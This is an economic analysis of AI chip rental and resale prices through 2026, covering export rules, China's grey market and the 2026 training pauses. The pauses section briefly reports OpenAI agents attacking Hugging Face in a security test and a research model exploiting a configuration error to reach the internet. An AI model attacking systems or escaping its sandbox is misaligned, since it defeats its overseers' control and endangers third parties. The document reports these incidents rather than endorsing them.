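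In the example, halving occupancy from 80% to 40% while the rent stayed at $3 would reduce the H100's value as much as halving the rent. Ornn found that the share of listed A100s in use rose from 74% to 90% between March and September 2026, while the number listed rose 13% and the rent rose 20%. Customers were therefore renting about 37% more A100s, six years after Nvidia introduced the chip.

### When owners switch chips off

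Owners keep renting out chips they have already bought as long as the rent covers the running cost, which is $0.60 an hour in the example. Interest on a loan doesn't change this, because the owner owes it whether or not the chip is running. Below $0.60, the owner saves money by switching the chip off. As more owners do this, supply shrinks and rents stop falling.

As the table shows, the owner needs $0.75 to keep the chip ready around the clock for customers who use it 80% of the time. If the owner can cut power during idle hours, the minimum is closer to $0.60.

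An owner can lose money on the investment long before reaching this point. Cheah calculated that somebody who spent $50,000 to buy and install an H100 in 2024 would lose money over five years if the rent started below $1.65 an hour, even with the chip in constant use. Some H100s rented for less than that the same year.

The $0.60 is an assumption, and the true minimum may be lower. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* gives 6.5 kilowatts as the maximum draw of a system with eight A100s. At $70 per megawatt-hour, electricity costs less than 6 cents an hour for each chip, before cooling. Most of the running cost is therefore probably space, cooling equipment and staff. An owner with many years left on a data-centre lease has to pay for the space even if the chips are off, and so might accept much less than $0.60.

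The minimum price is higher if the owner could earn more from the same electricity. When power is scarce, a company may replace old chips that still cover their costs with new ones that earn more. This is often impractical for A100s because they sit in air-cooled halls designed for about 20 kilowatts per rack, while a Blackwell rack draws 120 to 140 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. That helps explain why CoreWeave, a large neocloud, could sign a contract for A100s that runs into 2029.

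H100 rents so far do not show how low they could fall. The lowest price in Cheah's account is about $1 an hour, for short rentals of small groups of chips at the bottom of the market in 2024.

### China's idle data centres in 2025

In China, some data centres had so few customers in 2025 that owners removed their graphics cards and sold them. Tom's Hardware, citing DigiTimes, reported in *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* that customers were using less than 20% of the capacity. A data centre needed 70% to 75% to make a profit.

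At such low use, even a high rent can leave the owner with no profit. Using the H100 figures from the example, a chip that rents for $3 an hour but is in use only 20% of the time earns an average of $0.60 an hour over the year, which equals its running cost. An owner who expects that to continue should sell the chip at any price.

The Chinese operators could sell their cards at a good price. They were refurbishing 48-gigabyte models of the RTX 4090D, a version of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card for China. These sold for about $2,700 to $5,500 each, while the ordinary RTX 4090 had a list price of $1,600 in the United States. Owners would have needed three to five years to recover their investment by renting the cards out, and some had bank loans to repay.

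The glut of rented computing power in China did not make the cards themselves cheap, because buyers outside the data centres still wanted them and American export rules had made new supplies uncertain. Owners of H100s would probably find fewer buyers outside data centres.

### Why cheap rentals did not bring cheap new chips

While the composite index of H100 rental prices fell 57%, Epoch AI's estimated price for a new H100 fell only 13%, to $26,000, and Nvidia's yearly gross margin stayed above 70%.

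One reason is that cloud companies had collected much of the shortage premium, as retailers and resellers had with graphics cards during the mining booms. At $4.70 an hour, the H100 in the example would be worth about $79,000 if that rent lasted, far more than a new one cost in 2023, even including its share of the server's cost. New supply could therefore push rents down a long way before it stopped being worthwhile to buy an H100 and rent it out. At a steady $2.25 an hour, the chip would still be worth $30,000.

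Contract prices fell past that point too. At $1.70 an hour, an H100 is worth about $19,000, well below the price of a new one. Cheah had been advising people since 2024 to rent H100s instead of buying them. But by October 2025 Nvidia was mainly selling Blackwell chips, which do more work per hour and rent for more, so low H100 rents put little pressure on its prices.

A collapse in demand could lower rental prices for every generation of chip at once. If renting out Nvidia's newest chip no longer earned enough to justify its purchase price, Nvidia would have to cut that price or sell fewer chips.

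## Chips stranded by the export rules of 2025 and 2026

American export rules have twice cut off a group of buyers for Nvidia's chips within days. In April 2025 the US government stopped unrestricted sales to China of the H20, an accelerator Nvidia had designed for that market. In November 2026 it restricted data centres outside China that rent Nvidia's chips to Chinese companies. Both rules left owners holding chips without the customers they had planned for, so the two episodes give some idea of which prices fall first, although neither rule reduced demand for computation as a training halt would.

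### Why Nvidia wrote off the H20

Nvidia built the H20 to stay within earlier export limits on computing speed. By its specifications, it performs about 15% as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, although it reads its memory slightly faster. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the chip to China. In the quarter to 27 April 2025, Nvidia reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the rule and could not ship another $2.5 billion. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20s and for supplies it had promised to buy. It had first expected to lose $5.5 billion, but it could reuse some of the materials.

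Without a licence, Nvidia could not sell the H20 to Chinese buyers at any price, and buyers elsewhere could choose faster chips. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost $26,000 in 2025, so an H20 would have had to sell for about $3,900 to offer the same FLOP/s per dollar. Even that would have been a poor deal for a company training models, which would have needed nearly seven times as many chips, plus the servers, electricity and floor space to run them. Jensen Huang told analysts that Nvidia could neither sell the stock nor use it for something else.

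He was a little too pessimistic. When a chip runs a finished model, its speed often depends more on how fast it reads memory than on how fast it calculates, and the H20 compares well with the H100 on memory speed. In the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China and reversed $180 million of its earlier write-down. If that $180 million was the full cost of the chips, Nvidia sold them for 3.6 times what they cost, a margin of 72%, the same as its average that quarter. The margin was lower if the $180 million was only part of the cost, but these figures don't suggest that Nvidia had to sell the chips at a steep discount.

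Nvidia also had a reason to wait, since unsold H20s would regain their full value if Washington granted a licence. Washington granted some licences that August. Thubron recounts in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* that Washington wanted a share of the revenue in return, and that Beijing urged Chinese companies to avoid the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

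The loss of the Chinese market did not make Nvidia's other chips cheaper either. In May 2025 the company forecast revenue of $45 billion for the next quarter and said the rule had lowered that forecast by about $8 billion, or 15%. Yet its adjusted gross margin, which excludes the H20 charge and the later reversal, rose from 71.3% to 72.3%. Nvidia could sell its newer chips to customers in other countries, who were still short of them.

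### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them in other countries. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, had advised that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new rule a significant exception to that advice.

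Under the rule, which took effect on 19 November, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another restricted country. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s or H200s. The B300 is much faster, so by the same formula about 210 of them reach the limit, or 27 servers with eight chips each.

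An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several linked sites. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule can also cover chips already installed, if the operator later uses them for restricted customers. Operators that were serving such customers when the rule took effect have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

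A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt but must file monthly reports (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage in those countries and makes them likely buyers of equipment that local operators can no longer use.

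### Halted shipments and B300s for resale

Within ten days, Nvidia told its main manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Freedom Bunker's *Causing Sheer Chaos* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, adds that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that their orders could no longer be shipped. Nobody outside the companies knew whether the stop was temporary. One cloud executive complained that the 90 days had already started and that no one knew how to apply for a licence.

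Lenders reacted just as quickly. They put on hold a $480 million loan to Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips to serve ByteDance, and began reviewing a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centers, which serves ByteDance from Malaysia. An indebted operator without its expected tenants may have to sell chips quickly, as the indebted owner of one closed aerospace plant did with its machines. Investors were already worried about such borrowers elsewhere. By late November, the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, an American neocloud, implied about a 68% chance of default within five years.

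Mint, citing CNBC, reported that unusually many sellers approached potential buyers after the announcement, and that some of the talks involved thousands of B300s. Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, attributed the increase directly to the rule, and one seller said it was why they were selling. Goldman Sachs also noticed an unusual number of B300 systems on the second-hand market and expected a temporary glut.

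These reports describe chips offered for sale but include no confirmed buyers or completed sale prices. They are good evidence that the rule pushed chips onto the resale market, but not of how much the price of a used B300 fell.

### How far rents fell

Rental prices are easier to follow. Liquid Compute, a start-up that is building an exchange for computing capacity and tracks more than 200 data-centre companies, publishes a rental price index for the B300. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports the index's recent values. Parekh's *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026) gives Ornn's figures, CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) gives the SpaceX prices, and NOWnews gives the prices for long contracts.

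| Chip and source | Type of price | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300, Liquid Compute | Index across providers | End of October to 24 November | −7%, from $7.72 to $7.19 |
| B300, Ornn | Index of rental deals | From a peak in mid-October | −24% |
| H200, Ornn | Index of rental deals | From a peak in early November | −16% |
| B200, Ornn | Index of rental deals | 8 to 24 November | −9% |
| B200 and B300, SpaceX | Asking price, small clusters for short periods | Late November | −20% to −35%, from $15–15.50 to $10–12 |
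| Two Blackwell chips, Eugene Cheah | Agreed contracts of three to five years | Compared with the October average | Up to −20% |
| Some of Nvidia's most advanced chips, unnamed executive | Multi-year contracts | "Recent weeks" | −30% to −40% |

The two B300 indices differ partly because they start from different dates. Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, said that the price was already falling in October, so a comparison starting at the end of that month misses part of the decline. Even after the fall, the Liquid Compute index was 58% above its level of $4.55 a year earlier.

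The largest reported fall in long-term rates, 30–40%, has the weakest support. It comes from The Information's article *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, and NOWnews attributes it to one unnamed executive at a company that runs models for customers. Cheah, who described the earlier H100 glut, gave his smaller figure of up to 20% under his own name and based it on contracts he had just agreed. His figure is therefore reasonably well supported for at least one buyer, while 40% may describe a few unusual deals.

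As with the H100, a fall in rent lowers a chip's value by a larger percentage. If a B300 rents for $6 an hour, is in use 80% of the time and costs $1.20 an hour to run, a 20% fall in rent lowers its value by 27%, and a 35% fall lowers it by 47%.

Some rents had begun to recover by the end of the month. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300 on 28 November. The H100 and H200 also rose that week, and of the four chips, only the B300 was still getting cheaper. These prices are far above Liquid Compute's, so only the changes are worth comparing.

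### SpaceX's price cuts

SpaceX owns large clusters of Nvidia chips and rents much of their capacity to Anthropic and Google. In late November, SemiAnalysis told its clients that SpaceX had cut its short-term prices for small Blackwell clusters by 20–35%. At the midpoint of that range, a dollar bought about 1.4 times as much computing time as before.

New Street Research, an investment research firm, saw this as SpaceX bringing small customers' rates close to what Anthropic and Google already paid under their own contracts, rather than a price collapse. Google's reported payments to SpaceX support this view, since they work out at about $11.20 per chip-hour, within the new asking range of $10–12. The new price removed a shortage premium of about $4 an hour that small customers had been paying.

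But SpaceX had no reason to give up that premium while enough small customers would still pay it. New Street's explanation accounts for the size of the cut better than its timing. SemiAnalysis suggested that SpaceX was acting early because most of its leases are short and many newer chips will arrive in 2027.

SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic might not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. According to IT之家 (2026), Anthropic executives had told analysts that the company's agreement with SpaceX would not extend beyond the second quarter of 2027. Elon Musk disputed this, saying that Anthropic would very probably keep renting and wanted another 10 gigawatts of capacity. Neither company has confirmed what will happen to the H200s.

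SpaceX was already offering H200 capacity to other customers at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate of $6.53 that Parekh gives. It planned to make the chips available from early 2027, which seems to conflict with a lease that lasts until the middle of that year.

Even if the report is right, it doesn't show that Anthropic wants less computation. At $5 an hour, 50,000 chips in constant use would bring in about $2.2 billion a year. Anthropic's total payments to SpaceX were due to reach about $3.1 billion a month in December, or $37 billion a year, so the H200s would account for only about 6% of those payments. A company that gives up old chips while paying for more new ones lowers the price of the old ones even though its overall demand hasn't fallen.

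The terms of these contracts may matter more than this one cluster, because SpaceX's customers can cancel with 90 days' notice after an initial period. If Anthropic or Google stopped a large amount of work, the chips could be back on the rental market within months.

### Why rents fell in November

The rule cannot have started the fall, because B300 rents were already declining in October. Expectation of restrictions may have contributed even then, since people in the industry saw them coming. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, published before the rule, relays a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told cloud partners to reserve at least 51% of their services for customers outside China. Nvidia had not confirmed the instruction, which reportedly applied only to new deals. Neoclouds and their lenders were also asking Chinese customers for more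 money up front in case of a ban. This anticipation makes the effect of restrictions harder to isolate in November 2026 than in April 2025.

The rule does explain why the B300 did worse than other chips at the end of November. Most of the overseas data centres that served Chinese companies used the B300 or similar chips. Jain said operators across Asia with Chinese tenants had spare capacity and were looking for American customers to use it. One Singapore company told the Financial Times there were not enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States. The arrival of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips may also have hurt the B300 more than its cheaper predecessors, but Rubin had been shipping for months, so it does not easily explain a sudden rush of sellers.

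The number of displaced chips looks small beside the expected new supply. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate from June that manufacturers would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, up from 10.1 million in 2025. Tencent had agreed to rent 100,000 chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia, one of the largest known deals of this kind. Those chips would make up 0.6% of the shipments estimated for 2026. The comparison is rough because JPMorgan's total includes chips of very different speeds.

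Discounts on long contracts also suggest that new supply is a cause. Cheah got up to 20% off contracts of three to five years, while Ornn's short-term price for the B200 fell by only 9%. A temporary glut should lower short-term prices more than long-term ones. The pattern makes sense if customers and providers both expect chips to be more plentiful in 2027 and after. However, the evidence comes from one buyer's deals, or two if the unnamed executive is counted, and a customer who signs for five years can often get a better discount anyway.

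Sellers seemed keener than buyers at an event in San Francisco's market for computing contracts, run by Haight Street Compute, where 59% of the participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. Some were AI companies trying to pass on capacity they had already agreed to rent. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, maintained that the world had built far too little computing infrastructure. The excess of sellers can be consistent with his view, since a company may have too many chips this winter and still expect to need many more in a few years.

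On this evidence, long-term rates probably fell mainly because new supply was expected, and the rule added a sudden local surplus of B300s. Anthropic's reported decision cannot have had much direct effect so far, because the H200s had not yet become available.

### One chip with two prices

While owners of B300s in Singapore and Malaysia were looking for customers to rent them, buyers in China were paying several times the normal price for the same chip. The table gives reported prices for a server with eight B300s. The late 2025 and April prices come from The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* (2026), with the late 2025 price converted to dollars by Thubron. The October prices come from Tom's Hardware, and the latest come from the South China Morning Post, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026).

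| Date | Price in China | Price elsewhere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $590,000 | $500,000 | 1.2 |
| April 2026 | $1 million | $550,000 | 1.8 |
| October 2026 | $2.8 million | $600,000 | 4.7 |
| Late November 2026 | $3 million | $770,000–1.2 million | 2.5–3.9 |

In October a dollar bought nearly five times as much FLOP/s outside China as inside. Traders would normally close this gap by buying servers abroad and selling them in China, but export law makes that illegal. Servers therefore have to be smuggled in, and their price in China includes payment for the risk. The gap widened in the spring after American prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro and smuggling became harder.

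The ratio seems to have narrowed in November only because the price outside China came from higher listings. Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports offers of up to $3.4 million and puts the markup at five to six times the US price. The Chinese prices are uncertain too, because many are only asking prices. 财经杂志's *倒卖B300* follows a broker who spent two months looking for B300s in Shenzhen without completing a deal. He went to a hotel where an owner of servers was supposedly staying and found only dozens of other middlemen. One seller would sell a single server only if the buyer also signed for eight more to be delivered later.

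Rents inside and outside China differed much less than server prices did. In April, companies in China were paying up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, apparently for a whole B300 server. That is about $4.65 per chip-hour, only slightly more than the $4.55 Liquid Compute had recorded in its index the previous November. The servers could not legally enter China, but a Chinese company could send its work to a data centre in Malaysia, which limited what companies renting out servers in China could charge.

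The November rule takes away much of that choice. B300 rents in China rose by nearly 10% from the middle of the month, according to one reseller, while Liquid Compute's index fell. Another said that B300 servers had long been unavailable through his channels, even to rent, and that customers had to settle for an H200, an H100 or an A100.

A server bought for $3 million and run continuously for four years costs $10.70 per chip-hour, before electricity and other running costs. At $600,000, it costs $2.14. The Chinese buyer, who faces the $3 million price, would pay much less by renting at Liquid Compute's $7.19, if a provider abroad were allowed to accept the work.

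Chinese import controls are also a barrier. Tom's Hardware reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large imports, although Washington was licensing H200 sales case by case. This stock did not lower prices in mainland China, where a server with eight H200s cost more than $900,000, about three times as much as a year before.

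### Whether Nvidia's own prices moved

Short-term rents fell first, beginning with the B300 in October. Owners put chips up for resale after the rule of 16 November, and by the end of the month some long-term rents had fallen too. The market for new servers showed its first signs of weakness at about the same time. NOWnews reports that several suppliers were offering lower prices and faster delivery to clear their stock, but doesn't give the size of the discounts.

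These suppliers buy chips from Nvidia and sell complete machines, so they can cut their prices even if Nvidia doesn't cut its own. Other evidence suggests that server prices are rising. The lowest US listing for a B300 server in late November was $770,000, well above the $550,000 that Reuters had reported in April, although the two prices may not cover the same equipment. In August, Insider.gr relayed a Bloomberg report that server makers had told large customers to expect price increases in early 2027, in many cases more than 15%, because memory had become so expensive.

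There is no sign yet that Nvidia has lowered its own prices. Observer reports that Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in the quarter to October 2026 and assumed no Chinese sales of data-centre computing products in its forecast for the next quarter. It still expected total revenue to rise from $115.8 billion to about $130 billion, partly because the next quarter has an extra week. The same forecast has gross margin dipping because of higher costs, not lower prices.

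However, Nvidia issued that forecast on 17 November, the day after the rule came out, and Colette Kress said then that the company was still assessing the rule. Most of the price falls described here became public a week or more later. Goldman Sachs's European industrials desk now expects, as its base case, a temporary dip in data-centre orders in 2027. If that happens, Nvidia might at first only cancel its planned price increases.

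## The training pauses of August and September 2026

The export rules cut some buyers off while others still wanted more chips. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest users of accelerators, stopped some of their own training because they worried about what their models might do. This is the closest the industry has come to halting training, although the pauses lasted only weeks and much of the training continued.

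### What stopped and for how long

The pauses mainly affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. The tasks can involve running code or using the internet. In July, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a security test. On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then restored these workloads one at a time.

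On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and that it was holding back its largest planned RL run while it carried out smaller runs and tests. The largest run went ahead on 28 August, according to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*. On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments (the sets of tasks its models practise on) for several weeks.

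OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. OpenAI announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

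| Company | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL on the latest models it planned to release | Two weeks, before 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and some internal use of its most capable models | About 20 September to 1 October |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, announced on 31 August |

The September start date comes from counting back 11 days. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the model's internet access to 2 September, which may be a misprint for 20 September.

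### Share prices, rents and sales

Chip shares fell on 14 September, before OpenAI's second pause. Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed. South Korea's main share index opened 3.7% lower. The memory maker SK Hynix fell more than 5% and SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell more than 12%, according to the Chinese news agency Cailian Press.

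Cailian Press also reported that US chip shares were down 14% from their June peak, but much of the sector had weakened before the pauses became public. Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks* (2026) reported in late July that the storage company Sandisk had lost 36% since early June, and that the South Korean index had lost 34% in 25 trading days. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large US-listed chip companies, fell 6% over five days in mid-September, according to The Business Times' *Chipmaker stocks will weather any AI slowdown*. Memory prices, a more direct sign of hardware demand than share prices, did not change.

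Investors had reasons to doubt that a slowdown would hurt chip sales. One strategist told Cailian Press that AI companies would spend less on research and more on making money from their existing models. It was also unclear whether the companies would slow down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the company's share prospectus that Anthropic would not slow its development unless the rest of the industry did.

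Rents didn't fall either. Nebius raised its prices on 1 October, the day OpenAI resumed training, and Ornn's index for the B300 didn't peak until the middle of that month.

Nvidia's quarter from late July to 25 October covered nearly all of the pauses, yet its data-centre revenue rose 21% from the previous quarter to $107.6 billion, Tom's Hardware reported. Sales to hyperscalers rose 23%, and sales to neoclouds and other companies rose 18%.

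On 13 November SemiAnalysis cut its estimate of spending on accelerators in 2027 by 19%, to $627 billion, and its estimate for 2029 by 41%, but left 2026 almost unchanged. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) attributes most of the reduction to lower prices, including cheaper memory and thinner margins at Nvidia, and much less to lower volumes. The main reasons it gives for the cut are slower revenue growth at AI companies and tighter financing. SemiAnalysis therefore expects chips to get cheaper even if training continues.

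### How long a halt takes to reach chip sales

The pauses could hardly have affected Nvidia's results for that quarter. AI companies get most of their Nvidia chips through cloud companies, which order well in advance. A pause first leaves chips idle at the AI company. If the pause continues, the company rents less extra capacity and tries to renegotiate its contracts. Cloud companies then order fewer chips, but Nvidia's sales fall only after it has filled its existing orders.

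Neil Shah of Counterpoint, a market research firm, has suggested a lag of about six months. Counted from mid-August, that lag would put the effect in mid-February 2027, in a quarter whose results Nvidia will probably publish in May.

The lag could be longer. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If it had cut its plans in August 2026, the first affected capacity might not have been due until the second half of 2027. But orders can disappear quickly when customers run out of money, as Cisco found in 2001.

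Anthropic's contracts limit how fast it could cut back. The deals named in its prospectus add up to roughly $800 billion through 2036. Anthropic owes Google and Amazon at least $224.5 billion of that whether or not it uses the capacity. It also has $161.2 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom that it can't leave unless one side defaults. The largest contract it can easily exit is with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, or about 15% of the total. That contract's 90-day cancellation clause applies once the initial periods expire in January and March 2027.

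Most of Anthropic's least flexible contracts are for chips designed by Google and Amazon, while the SpaceX contract is for Nvidia chips. If Anthropic needed less computing, it might therefore give up Nvidia capacity first, even if it would rather keep those chips.

Nvidia's supply commitments rose by $111 billion during the quarter of the pauses. Of the $390 billion total, it expects to take $69 billion by late January 2027 and $203 billion in the following fiscal year. Components could therefore keep arriving for more than a year after customers stopped ordering.

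### How AI companies divide their computing

How much demand a halt would remove depends on what counts as training. A final training run produces a model that the company intends to release. Experiments are the many smaller runs and tests that researchers use to decide how to train that model. Internal use is inference for the company's own staff, such as when a model writes code for them. Serving is inference for customers, paying or free.

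Anthropic's accounts give the best recent figures for one company, although they combine the first three categories. Tom's Hardware used the prospectus to estimate this breakdown of Anthropic's computing costs.

| Use | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | 44% | 27% |
| Serving free users, at most | 5% | 7% |
| Training, experiments and internal use, at least | 51% | 66% |
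| Total cost | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Serving became a smaller share of the total even though Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold, perhaps partly because the company didn't have enough chips to serve everyone who wanted to use its models. These are shares of cost, which may differ from shares of chip time because Anthropic pays more per unit for capacity it rents at short notice.

The available estimate for OpenAI is older. Transformer's October 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites a figure of 44% for inference, which leaves 56% for training and experiments.

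The same article suggests that a single run might use only a small part of that. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. In pretraining, a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. A pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP, more than OpenAI used for GPT-5, would have occupied about half of those GPUs for three months. Josh You thought this would have been irresponsible, because OpenAI needed the chips to serve users and run experiments.

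Using half the chips for three months takes up one-eighth of a year's chip time. If these proportions still hold, a ban on only the largest runs might free about a tenth of a leading company's computing, while a ban on all training and experiments could free more than half. The narrow ban might free less than a tenth, because researchers would probably use some of the freed chips for more experiments.

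Amodei has estimated that about half of the whole industry's spending on AI computing goes to inference. That is more than Anthropic's own share, probably because many companies run models but train few or no frontier models. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* takes the figure from an analysis by Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank.

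### Using a training cluster to serve customers

Colossus 1 shows that chips bought for training can serve users instead. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built the cluster in Memphis to train its Grok models. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic rented all of it from SpaceX, which had taken over xAI. Anthropic said it would use the capacity mainly to raise its customers' usage limits.

The cluster has about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, a mixture that works badly for training. A large training run divides each step among many chips, which must combine their results before any can start the next step. If an H100 needs one second for its part and a GB200 needs 0.4 seconds, the GB200 is idle 60% of the time. xAI reportedly got only 11% of the cluster's theoretical speed, compared with 40% or more at Meta and Google.

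Inference avoids most of this waiting. A small group of identical chips can hold a copy of the model and answer requests on its own, so the GB200s can serve some customers while the H100s serve others.

Mirae estimated that the cluster could earn $5–6 billion a year in rent. For 220,000 chips running all year, that is $2.60 to $3.10 per chip-hour, close to what an H100 alone cost to rent in 2026. An inefficient training cluster was therefore still worth a normal rent to a company with customers waiting. But xAI had already moved its training to the newer Colossus 2 cluster, so its demand for chips had not fallen. The deal is good evidence that the switch is technically possible, but much weaker evidence that rents would hold if every company freed its training chips at once.

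Older chips also add less inference capacity than their peak speed suggests. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimates of how many requests each type of chip can handle at once when the model is working as an agent with a long record of earlier work in memory. By these estimates, one GB300 can do as much of this work as eight H200s, although its advantage in peak speed is much smaller. Long tasks need a lot of fast memory and fast connections between chips, and newer systems have more of both.

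By that measure, the 200,000 H100s and H200s in Colossus 1 could serve no more of these requests than 25,000 GB300s. The estimate is uncertain, because when Epoch checked its predictions against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 handled only about half as much work as predicted. If the prediction for the H200 was accurate, the older chips would match 50,000 GB300s.

A halt could also free newer chips. Colossus 2 consists entirely of Blackwell chips. In mid-2026, that generation accounted for 73% of the world's capacity for this kind of inference but only 50% of its peak computing speed. Stopping a run on such a cluster could therefore add more to the supply of inference than the cluster's share of peak speed implies.

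A company whose contract makes it pay for chips whether or not it uses them will usually try to use them itself first. If it has too few customers, it may rent or sell the spare capacity to others. In July 2026, Meta said it would do this, and chip shares fell partly as a result, according to Investor.bg, relaying a CNBC report. The head of Cerebras called Meta and xAI unusual cases and said the industry as a whole was still short of computing power, though he had an interest in saying so because his company sells chips.

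### Whether customers would use the extra capacity

Anthropic says in its prospectus that customers have consistently wanted more computing than it had. It runs all its chips as one shared pool, so it can move them between training and serving. But at most 34% of its spending on computing goes to serving paying and free users, so moving everything else to serving would nearly triple its capacity for customers. It would need to keep some chips for its own staff, but even doubled capacity would take many more requests to fill.

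Recent spending by American businesses gives some reason to doubt that such demand exists at current prices. Ramp, a corporate card company, tracks its customers' spending on AI tokens, the units of text that a model reads or writes. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that this spending jumped 42% in July but grew only 1.5% across August and September. In October it rose 1.65% from September, while the average price of a token fell 21%. If that fall came within the month, customers used about 29% more tokens for almost the same money.

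Eric Glyman, Ramp's co-chief executive, said that the Jevons paradox had broken. The paradox is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. AI investors had similarly expected falling prices to raise usage so much that total spending would grow. Glyman thought many business tasks no longer needed a more capable model, but said the change might be temporary, according to Freedom Bunker's *It’s Very Clear In The Data* (2026). The figures cover only a few months and one card company's customers, and 1% of the companies account for 80% of the spending.

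If Anthropic's customers spent the same total amount regardless of token prices, Anthropic would have to cut its price by two-thirds to sell three times as many tokens. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 would still have been $16.3 billion, well above its total computing bill of $8.95 billion. It could therefore fully use its existing chips and afford to keep them, but buying more would bring in no extra revenue. So Nvidia could still receive far fewer orders even if the chips freed from training were all used for inference.

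The freed chips might also stand idle more often. A training run keeps its chips busy all week. On Ramp, Sunday accounted for 6.3% of weekly token use in the third quarter of 2026, less than half of the 14.3% it would have if use were spread evenly. Ramp's economists concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI work. Agents working around the clock would fill more of the idle hours, but Sunday's share had fallen from 9.8% at the end of 2025.

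### Why the pauses did not lower prices

One explanation is that demand from users absorbed the chips freed by the training pauses. Anthropic's shared pool of chips, the Colossus 1 deal and the rise in rents all make this plausible. But OpenAI, which stopped the most training, did not say in its August post whether it had moved idle chips to serving ChatGPT. If OpenAI raised usage limits during those weeks, that would be better evidence.

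The pauses were also too small to test that explanation. OpenAI's two-week pause and its September pause lasted 25 days in total. If training and experiments still took up 56% of the company's computing, stopping all of them on those days would have freed about 15% of a quarter's computing. The real figure was lower, because smaller runs continued in August and the September pause applied only to the most capable models.

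Nobody had a reason to give chips back, either. OpenAI expected to resume training, and a company does not cancel a multiyear contract because it has spare chips for two weeks. Even if every freed chip had stood idle, cloud companies would have collected the same rent and Nvidia would have delivered the same orders. The fact that prices did not fall is therefore weak evidence that inference would absorb the chips freed by a longer halt.

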